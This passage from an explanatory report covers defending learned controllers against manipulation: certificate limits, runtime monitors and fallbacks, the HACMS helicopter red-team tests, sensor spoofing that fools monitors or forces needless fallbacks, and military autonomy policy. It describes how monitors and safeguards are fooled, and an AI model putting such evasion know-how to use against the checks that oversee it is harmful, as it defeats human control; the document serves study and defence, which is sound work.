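The drone will also pass through heights where the right action changes from climbing to holding, and there the votes split almost evenly and r falls close to zero. More noise widens the certificate if the votes still agree, but it also makes the policy act on less accurate readings. Cullen and colleagues cite several attempts to extend smoothing from image classifiers to reinforcement learning, but say most certification work still focuses on classifiers.

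### What the proof takes for granted

An attacker can try to create conditions that a proof doesn't cover. The cruise-control proof assumes that the cars start at least 79 metres apart and that the leading car brakes only moderately. A hostile driver could cut in at 20 metres or brake much harder. The proof also assumes that the controller receives the true distance, so it doesn't apply to a car with a spoofed lidar.

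The equations of motion may also be wrong. In the quadrotor queries, another small neural network, trained to imitate the real equations, computes the drone's movement, so the 68 proofs apply to the imitation. A small modelling choice can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a simulated pendulum into its safe range in time if the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modelled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

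The model also includes people. Sasaki and colleagues' comparison includes VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. In one scenario, the pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. When told to climb, the pilot can accelerate upwards at 0.25, 0.29 or 0.33 g. Using the same network in both cases, two tools proved that the requirement holds for a pilot who always picks the middle option and found a violation for one who always picks the worst.

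The violation in this example breaks the specification but is not a near-collision. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally, so when they come within 100 feet vertically during the first ten seconds, they are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. A specification can also leave out a real danger, and then a correct proof gives no protection against it.

Finally, the proof applies only to the network that the tool analysed, so it does not cover a different network that an attacker installs through a corrupted update. Verified operating-system software can make such a replacement harder.

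### Does certified robustness make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues' main objection to certification is that a certificate shows how far an input can move without changing the answer, but not whether the answer is correct. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image can have a certificate for every image and still be useless. An input that has already been altered can also have a certificate. If someone spoofs the drone's altimeter by 30 metres, the policy may choose the wrong action and still have a certificate covering readings within 5.5 metres of the false one.

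What a certificate covers also depends on how it measures the size of a change. Many certificates use the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input number. The Atari policies described earlier take in 28,224 numbers. If an attacker changes every one of them by 1/255, the overall change is 168/255, or about 0.66, so a certificate for changes of up to 0.5 doesn't cover it. Yet 1/255 per pixel was enough to make an ordinary Pong agent lose every game. A slight rotation of the image can also fall outside a certificate, because it changes many pixels by large amounts.

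Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so developers should share them only with people they trust. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead buyers to neglect other protections, which they call "security theater".

A proof still removes a whole class of attacks. A better search broke the 12 language-model defences described earlier, but no search can find a counterexample inside a set that a correct proof covers. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates improve security even when they don't make it complete, but think the risk of false confidence is high.

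Their main objection is strongest for image classifiers, where nobody can define in general what makes an image a stop sign. Verification tools can check more than whether an answer stays the same. The ACAS Xu properties specify which advisories are wrong in a given situation, and a network that always gave the same advisory would probably violate some of them. A barrier certificate goes further because it covers what happens to the aircraft or robot, not only the network's answer. These properties still depend on accurate sensor readings, so spoofing remains a threat.

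A proof is realistic and worth having for a small controller with a few trustworthy inputs, such as one that limits a pump's dose. But when a network steers from camera images, engineers can't yet specify every image the camera might capture on a road, so even a perfect verification tool would have no complete set of inputs to check.

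## How can a system stay safe when its learned part is fooled?

Runtime assurance pairs a learned controller with a simple, trusted monitor. The monitor checks the situation while the controller runs and replaces the controller's action with a safe one when the system is about to cross a limit. For example, a network that steers a car from camera images is too complex for a complete safety proof, but a monitor can use simple arithmetic to check that the car can still stop before the nearest obstacle. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the safe action, however complex the learned controller is.

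### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Its inventors wanted a safe way to test new controllers on dangerous systems and to update them during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller normally runs the system, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe. A simpler safe controller, or fallback, only has to keep the system out of danger. Many times a second, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still prevent harm if it took over at the next check. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the fallback immediately.

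Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². A car that brakes at rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a), which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. Reading the sensors and applying the brakes also take time. If these delays total half a second, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down, so the monitor must act by the time the obstacle is 50 metres away.

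Even 50 metres is too late in the worst case, when the learned controller accelerates during the delay. At 3 m/s² for half a second, the car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s, then needs another 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore act at about 57 metres, or about 103 metres on a wet road that halves the braking rate.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, divides the system's states into three nested sets. The safe set contains every state in which no harm has occurred yet, which for the car means any distance above zero. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm, which at 20 m/s means 40 metres or more. The smallest set contains the states in which the monitor does not intervene in the learned controller's decisions, which means 57 metres or more. Al-Eryani calls confusing the first two sets a common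 error. A car 30 metres from the obstacle is still undamaged, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

### Runtime assurance on aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM International describes this design in F3269, which it published for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended to other aircraft in 2021. Under the standard, a monitor supervises a "complex function", such as a learned controller, and can hand over to one or more recovery functions. The developer must show that the monitor and recovery functions are dependable, but not that the complex function is.

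The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may faint during a tight turn or lose track of the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. To avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, it waits until just before a crash becomes unavoidable. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, but they were in danger by accident, not because of an attack. If an attacker falsified the aircraft's position, the system would compare its path with the wrong part of the map.

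### Shields and filters

Shielding applies runtime assurance to reinforcement learning. Software uses a simplified model of the task to work out in advance which actions always leave a way to stay safe. The shield then removes all other actions from the policy's choices, or replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. It can also do this during training, so a robot doesn't have to crash to learn.

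Suppose a warehouse robot has seven free squares ahead. It is moving three squares per step and can change its speed by one square per step. Speeding up to four would leave three free squares, but the robot would then need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares to stop. The shield blocks this action, even though the robot wouldn't hit anything during that step. Continuing at three leaves four squares, and the robot needs only 2 + 1 = 3 to stop, so the shield allows it.

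A safety filter is gentler than a switch because it changes the learned controller's command as little as possible. It might turn a sharp acceleration into a mild one instead of braking hard. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against calling all such methods "safe" without qualification. Some are proven safe for a simplified model, some are proven safe under disturbances up to a stated size, and others have only worked in hardware tests. It also recommends that developers report the longest possible delay, how much control the fallback has, and which sensors it depends on.

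### Keeping intruders away from the monitor

A monitor is useless if an attacker can rewrite it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how easily researchers rewrote the software of ordinary cars. A typical car then had 30 to 100 small computers on linked networks. In 2010, a team plugged into a car's diagnostic port and showed they could replace the software on all of them. A year later, they did it without touching the car. One method used a song that played normally on a PC but exploited a bug in the car's CD player.

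Separation limits the damage from such a bug. If the CD player can't send commands to the brakes, someone who takes it over can't use it to stop the car. CaMeL applies the same principle to language-model agents by separating planning from reading.

Signed updates protect the software itself. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the device refuses any software without a valid signature. This would block malware from an infected repair-shop computer, which was another of the team's attack routes, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the key. The device should also refuse older versions, because an attacker could otherwise install a genuine update with a known flaw.

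Separation depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and decides which programs can communicate. An attacker who takes over the kernel can remove every barrier. The research group Data61 therefore built a small kernel called seL4, with about 10,000 lines of code, and proved that it always behaves as its specification requires. The computer-checked proof is about 480,000 lines long. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11. In a standard test of message speed, seL4 needed 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel.

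A program on seL4 can use memory or contact another program only with a permission that the kernel manages. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe proofs that no program can gain permissions or change data beyond what the system's policy allows. Under stricter settings, a program also can't read another's data without permission. The proofs don't cover information that leaks through timing, such as how long an operation takes.

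### HACMS and the hacked helicopter

DARPA tested these ideas on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

A red team of professional hackers had six weeks for each assessment and full access to the source code and design documents. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they also took part in design meetings. They could not physically tamper with the aircraft, because the programme concentrated on remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once. DARPA also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

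The original aircraft were easy to hack. The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the Little Bird within an hour because of configuration and memory problems in third-party software. Klein and colleagues write that the team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

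In the first of three 18-month phases, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or didn't come from an authorised sender. The red team spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed.

The second phase was more realistic, because a manufacturer can rarely replace all of an aircraft's software. Each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which handled the radio link and the camera. The mission computer now ran seL4, which confined the camera software to its own partition running ordinary Linux. The researchers gave the red team full administrator control of that partition, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. During a quadcopter flight, the red team destroyed the camera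 software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

Klein and colleagues compare this work on an existing system to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Engineers first ran the unchanged program in a virtual machine on seL4, a step that added no security by itself. They then split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, to run directly on seL4. Boeing engineers who weren't specialists in formal proof did most of this work on the Little Bird.

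The third phase added a geofence, a monitor that overrides all other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The geofence is a form of runtime assurance, and seL4 protects it from tampering. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, during two attacks. One came from a virus on a USB device that a maintenance worker might have plugged in, and the other from camera software that tried to change the route. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that two test pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

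The red team's final report found the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack". DARPA makes the stronger claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The proofs about seL4 support much of that claim, but Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they argued only informally from the kernel's security to that of the whole aircraft. The Little Bird's flight computer also ran an unverified commercial operating system and relied on the mission computer to keep attackers out. The case for the whole helicopter's security therefore rests on a proof of its most important barrier and on the fact that skilled attackers didn't find a way around it.

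### What the kernel cannot prevent

HACMS treated every command from an authorised operator as legitimate, including a command to crash, because a military operator may have good reason to give one. Cofer and colleagues accept that an attacker who takes over an operator's identity can therefore also order a crash. They also couldn't prevent jamming.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful commands that look valid. One drone autopilot will open the parachute while the drone is still climbing, although its own manual forbids this. Another lets the operator raise the maximum pitch rate to 1,800 degrees per second, but with certain other settings the drone crashes at 221, so settings that are each within their limits can be dangerous in combination. The paper's design uses the seL4 microkernel to isolate the flight software and adds a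 monitor that checks whether each command makes sense in the current situation. Without the isolation, an attacker who had taken over the network software could bypass the monitor.

A fooled vision network running in the Little Bird's camera partition couldn't rewrite the flight software, but it could still use its permitted channel to report falsely that the path is clear. Klein and colleagues say that the mission software must check the data it receives from the camera partition. That check requires another source of information about the outside world.

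### When the monitor is fooled too

A monitor that uses the same camera as the learned controller can fail for the same reason. Suppose an attacker makes the car in the braking example overestimate every distance by 20%. The monitor still acts when the obstacle appears to be 57 metres away, but the true distance is 47.5 metres. Even if the learned controller doesn't accelerate, the car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s.

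Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested this weakness in a driving simulator. The simulated car's emergency braking and adaptive cruise control both relied on lidar. The car never crashed in normal highway driving, but it crashed in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle in front disappeared from the lidar software's output for more than 0.4 seconds. The braking software treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and restarted its risk estimate, so it braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The researchers put the errors directly into the lidar software's output, so the results show what a successful attack could do, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

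More sensors help if the attacker can't control most of them. If one distance sensor shows 30 metres and another shows 80, the monitor can detect the conflict but not identify the false reading. With a third sensor, a majority vote gives the true distance even if one reading is false. In general, finding the true distance takes 2q + 1 such sensors when an attacker controls q of them.

Al-Eryani proved a broader version of this rule for linear models, in which sensors may measure different but related things. A monitor that interrupts the learned controller only when necessary can keep the system safe against an attacker with q channels if and only if the measurements still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q channels are removed. The exact result assumes no delay and no measurement noise. With noise, the monitor has a small probability of being wrong.

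Protecting a few sensors well is often cheaper than adding many vulnerable ones. Al-Eryani simulated a mobile phone network with six cells, in which phones report their load and an attacker may own some of them. Once the attacker could not reach three counters inside the base stations, the monitor could tolerate false data on all six channels from the phones. For a car, the equivalent might be a separate radar with its own processor, provided it could measure the distance to the obstacle by itself.

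If the readings leave more than one possibility, the monitor can prepare for the worst of them. If one reading puts an obstacle 30 metres away and another puts it at 80, the monitor would brake as if it were 30 metres away. In Al-Eryani's simulation, where a load above 1 meant failure, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred interpretation never switched, and the load reached 52.9. A monitor that considered every interpretation switched in time and kept the load below 0.6.

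In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) use the same approach for cameras. Their filter assumes an attacker may have changed each pixel by up to a fixed amount, and uses a network verification tool to calculate every position the vehicle could be in. If the planned command might be unsafe for any of those positions, the filter chooses the safest command for the whole set. They tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Altered images steered the aircraft off the runway when the filter was off, but with the filter on, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the images. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

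The images in that test had only 8 × 16 pixels, and the amount of calculation the filter needs in advance grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the vehicle's state. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how much an attack can change the pixels. An attacker who paints a false centreline on the runway could far exceed that limit.

### Triggering the fallback on purpose

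An attacker can also exploit a cautious monitor by feeding it false data that makes it interrupt the machine for no reason. Al-Eryani concludes that considering every interpretation of the data prevents the safety failure, but that an attacker who pushes the system close enough to its limit can always force it to switch to the fallback.

The fallback can also cause accidents. When Ganiuly and colleagues added a phantom obstacle on the highway, the car braked hard in 41.8% of runs. It never hit anything, but in more than a third of those cases the gap to another vehicle fell below 1.2 seconds, which raised the risk of a rear-end collision.

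The researchers then required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. But most of the phantoms had lasted less than 0.3 seconds, and an attacker who knew the rule would keep the phantom in place longer. The rule also delays the response to real obstacles. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 metres, so the monitor in the braking example would have to act that much earlier.

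Better sensors and signed messages don't help against a person who actually steps in front of the car, so the fallback has to be acceptable even when an opponent chooses when to trigger it.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fail-safe system enters a harmless state when something goes wrong, as when a train brakes after losing its signal. This works only if a harmless state exists. Stopping an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. A drone that switches off its motors falls on whatever is below. Many drones return home when they lose their radio link, but this can show an enemy where the operator is, and a drone with a spoofed position may fly to the wrong place. The Little Bird also had a planned response to a lost link, and anyone with a strong enough jammer could have triggered it.

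Where no harmless state exists, designers need a fail-operational system, which continues its essential work after a fault, though perhaps less well. Such a system is harder to build than a fail-safe one. A fail-safe car needs only two distance sensors because it can stop whenever they disagree, but a fail-operational car needs at least three to continue safely with one false reading. Its backup controller also needs separate power and software, and must be able to do the essential work rather than only shut the machine down.

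A graded fallback adds milder responses between normal operation and a full stop. If the car in the braking example slows from 20 to 10 m/s when its sensors disagree, its braking distance falls from 40 metres to 10, and it travels only 5 metres during the half-second delay instead of 10. It can then wait for better information before deciding whether to stop, and a false alarm does much less harm. In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation, slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% in runs where the car in front disappeared, while average travel time rose by 6.8%.

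A system can also have several trusted fallback controllers and choose the one that suits the situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for mobile robots. During operation, the system calculates the states from which each fallback can recover. A larger set of recoverable states lets the learned controller work for longer before the monitor interrupts it. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose controller had learned by copying examples. The tests did not include attacks by an opponent who knew how the system chose between its fallbacks.

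Designers also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If the monitor returns control as soon as the readings look normal, an attacker can make the machine switch back and forth. If it waits for a technician, one false alarm can put the machine out of service for the day. Requiring independent sensors to agree for a set time is a reasonable compromise, but an attacker who can keep disturbing the sensors can hold the machine in its fallback indefinitely. The fallback therefore needs to stay safe for as long as the machine may be needed, and ten minutes is not enough for a patient who needs a pump all night.

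## What design principles have been proposed for military autonomy?

A military drone has to work while a trained, funded enemy with engineers and radio equipment tries to make it fail. The enemy can also study captured drones. When Russia's V2U attack drone appeared over Ukraine in 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and published what it found, including a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor. An army that recovers such a computer intact may also recover the model stored on it, and can then take its time searching the copy for failures.

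Opponents can also adapt within weeks. In written testimony to the US Congress in 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the example of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Its success rate was about 70% when Ukraine first used it, but 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Even an accurate test before delivery would not have predicted this drop, because Russian forces had not yet encountered the shell.

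Military operators have little time to correct an autonomous system's error. A pharmacist may catch a software agent's wrong prescription before the patient takes the drug, but a missile can reach its target within a minute or two.

### Does autonomy remove a weakness or add one?

Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this link their critical weakness, because most drones that lose it to jamming, hills or distance crash or drift off course. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Watling and Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly because of Russian jamming.

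A drone that can fly the last stretch to its target autonomously doesn't need a communications link when jamming is strongest. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, estimated in an earlier study (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit uses nearly seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and one or two with it. These are wartime estimates that can't be checked in controlled trials, but the difference is large enough to explain why both sides want the technology.

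In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, people still chose the final targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and use onboard vision to identify targets. Russia's V2U drone reportedly goes further and can find and attack targets without an operator, but it is unclear how well it does this. A CSIS paper states that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy of this kind, with Russia coming closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The evidence is firmer for narrower functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, which are routine in Ukraine.

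The argument against autonomy is that an opponent can deceive the model. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Decoys also fool human operators. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

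For the army that uses the drones, autonomy probably reduces exposure to interference overall. A jammer needs no knowledge of a drone's software and can stop every drone that uses the same frequencies. To deceive a vision model, the opponent has to learn or guess how it works and then disguise each target, and in the tests on commercial cars, patterns designed on one model often failed on another. The balance of risk may be different for people near the target. A jammed drone usually misses, but a deceived one may accurately hit the wrong thing, and nobody can call it back without a link.

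Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy. Both sides now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video in place of a radio link. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Most of the requirements relevant to manipulation apply to both types, but not to unarmed drones or cyber weapons.

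The directive treats successful manipulation as a failure of the weapon. Its list of causes includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain as well as coding errors and human mistakes, so a manufacturer can't excuse a wrong strike by blaming the enemy. The same definition rules out never engaging a target, which would be the easiest way to be robust. A weapon that did this would be like the agent in the two-state example, which could resist every attack by ignoring its observations but then earned only half the reward.

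The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The word "adaptive" matters because many published defences survived fixed attacks but failed against attackers who studied them. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient" or state whether the testers should know how the weapon's defences work. A programme office could satisfy the wording by giving a red team one week and no documents, or by giving it six weeks and the source code, as the hackers in DARPA's HACMS programme had.

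For cyber security, designers must add protection against tampering and follow the department's general security standards, in proportion to the harm an intruder could cause. Tamper protection is especially useful when an enemy may capture the weapon. The directive also requires weapons that use AI to be designed to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must repeat the cyber tests on these weapons and check that the AI can be quickly reprogrammed with new data. Quick reprogramming helps an army respond to a new decoy, but an attacker could use the same channel to install a corrupted model, so each update needs a signature and at least some retesting.

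Every engagement has to stay within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. These limits reduce the harm even when an adversary deceives the weapon. A munition that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes can reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. Cutting the flight to 10 minutes reduces that area to about 870 square kilometres. A timer inside the weapon can enforce the time limit without any outside signal. An area limit is easier to defeat because it depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. A spoofer who shifts that estimate by 5 kilometres shifts the permitted area by the same distance.

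If a weapon can't stay within its limits, it must break off the engagement or get operator input before continuing. Operator input requires a radio link, which the opponent may be jamming, so a weapon designed to work without a link has to break off. Breaking off is safe for bystanders, but an opponent who learns what triggers it can protect a target by triggering it every time.

Finally, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2016 US statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, described this standard as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A person need not approve each shot, and a commander can exercise judgment in advance by choosing the target type, place and time. However, that judgment depends on what the commander expects the weapon to meet,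 and the opponent can change the scene after launch.

### Approval, exceptions and changing countermeasures

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if, among other things, the enemy countermeasures it is expected to meet differ substantially from those the officials considered. This is one of the directive's best ideas because it makes officials reconsider the threat model. But a change in countermeasures alone does not trigger a new review, so an unmodified weapon could lose its effectiveness as quickly as Excalibur did and keep its approval. The armed services must still watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.

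Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including those that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The testing requirements still apply in both cases, but senior officials no longer check that the tests included hostile action.

### The update that was due in September 2026

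On 5 June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No updated version appears to have been published by early December, and any changes officials have agreed on are not public. The 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy.

Outside experts have mostly asked for changes to the definitions. CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones and munitions. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, shows why this matters for security. It combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and allied intelligence with reports that civilians submit through a chatbot, so anyone who can submit a report can try to plant a false target. If a future version chose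 targets and ordered strikes, testing only the drone would miss this vulnerability.

Just Security calls for a clearer definition of the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In its example, a drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. An opponent could create this situation on purpose by scattering the tanks and leaving decoys or civilian vehicles in their place.

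Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon's planned command, announced in September 2026, is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and may get powers to buy its own equipment. The 2023 directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing resistant weapons. Commanders of other combatant commands mainly have to use weapons as approved. If the new command both buys drones and fights with them, it would need the testing duties too, preferably with testers who don't report to the people who want to use the drones quickly.

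### NATO, the Political Declaration and the UN talks

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability covers safety, security and robustness, which allies should test throughout a system's life. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy also warns that adversaries will try to exploit defects in allied AI, and calls for protection against interference, manipulation and sabotage. It suggests security audits and threat analysis, but leaves the methods to the allies.

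The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. The declaration asks states to test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI within well-defined uses, to train the people who use it, and to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Security" could include protection against attacks, but none of the measures mentions deception or hacking. A government could meet most of them with ordinary reliability tests.

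At the United Nations, countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Their expert group adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, states that develop or buy such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. A later draft of elements for a possible agreement, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for realistic tests and for measures against biased data and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), but it does not mention hacking or spoofing.

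Some provisions of the draft would still limit the harm from manipulation. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. If a weapon can make only two attacks before it needs a new order, deceiving it can cause at most two wrong attacks, whatever method the opponent uses. The draft would also prohibit using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. This arguably covers weapons that an opponent can easily redirect, but the argument would be much stronger if the draft explicitly mentioned hostile interference.

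The expert group adopted its final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting a week later, the group's chair listed the text's main subjects as a definition, the law of war, human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

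The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Countries gave the expert group two more years to draft an international instrument and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Support for some form of international control is broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). But the consensus rule lets a few military powers block a treaty. Public debate has also focused far more on human control than on hacking.

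| | Legal force | Deliberate manipulation | General safety and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | Binding within the US Department of Defense | Names jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and supply-chain infiltration; requires tests against adaptive adversaries | Limits on time and area; human judgement; a way to deactivate the weapon |
| **NATO strategy (2021)** | Political commitment | Calls for protection against interference, manipulation and sabotage | Testing throughout the system's life; deactivation |
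| **Political Declaration (2023)** | Not binding | Mentions security but no kind of attack | Testing, training and deactivation |
| **UN guiding principles (2019)** | Not binding | Ask states to consider hacking and data spoofing | Human responsibility; risk assessment |
| **UN draft elements (December 2025)** | Undecided | No kind of attack mentioned | Limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements; deactivation |

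### How the Pentagon tests resistance

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, looked for defences that work against broad classes of attack, since a defence against one known attack soon goes out of date. GARD also produced shared testing tools. Armory is a test bed that runs attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions, so that researchers can compare results. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in real places, taken from various distances and angles. In 2024, DARPA began transferring GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

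GARD's tools mainly test models. A weapon also has radios, several sensors, a flight controller and a crew, any of which could block an attack or make it worse. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a newer DARPA programme, tests the whole system. It starts from the premise that the operational risks are largely unknown. Researchers have often demonstrated poisoning, adversarial patterns and model theft, but mostly in laboratories, and the military has had no established way to find out which would work against a fielded system.

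SABER is building a red team whose tools and methods others can copy. The team selects or develops physical, cyber and electronic warfare attacks, as well as attacks on the AI itself. It then tries them in exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military expects to field within one to three years.

Combining the four kinds of attack is the most valuable part of the design. Suppose a drone checks its camera against satellite navigation. A printed pattern that fools the camera may fail on its own because the camera's position estimate won't match the satellite reading. Jamming the satellite signal may also fail, since the drone can still navigate by camera. But a team that jams the signal first and then shows the pattern attacks the camera when the drone has nothing to check it against. Four specialist teams that each tested one kind of attack could all pass the drone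 and miss this weakness.

No results from SABER's exercises appear to be public, and full results may never be, because a list of attacks that work would help an opponent. A summary could still be useful if it included the number of attempts, what the attackers knew and how long they had. The premise that the risks are largely unknown is still fair for attacks on the models, but it is out of date for jamming and decoys, because the war in Ukraine has provided plenty of evidence about them.

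### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Many of these texts rely on human supervision to catch problems that tests miss. Two incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how this supervision can fail. Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and it can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval.

On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for such missiles were very broad. The battery received no reply when it asked the Tornado to identify itself, and it had no working link to the wider network that could have corrected the error. The battery's crew had about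 a minute to decide and believed that the missile was heading for them. A person approved the launch, but had no more information than the computer did.

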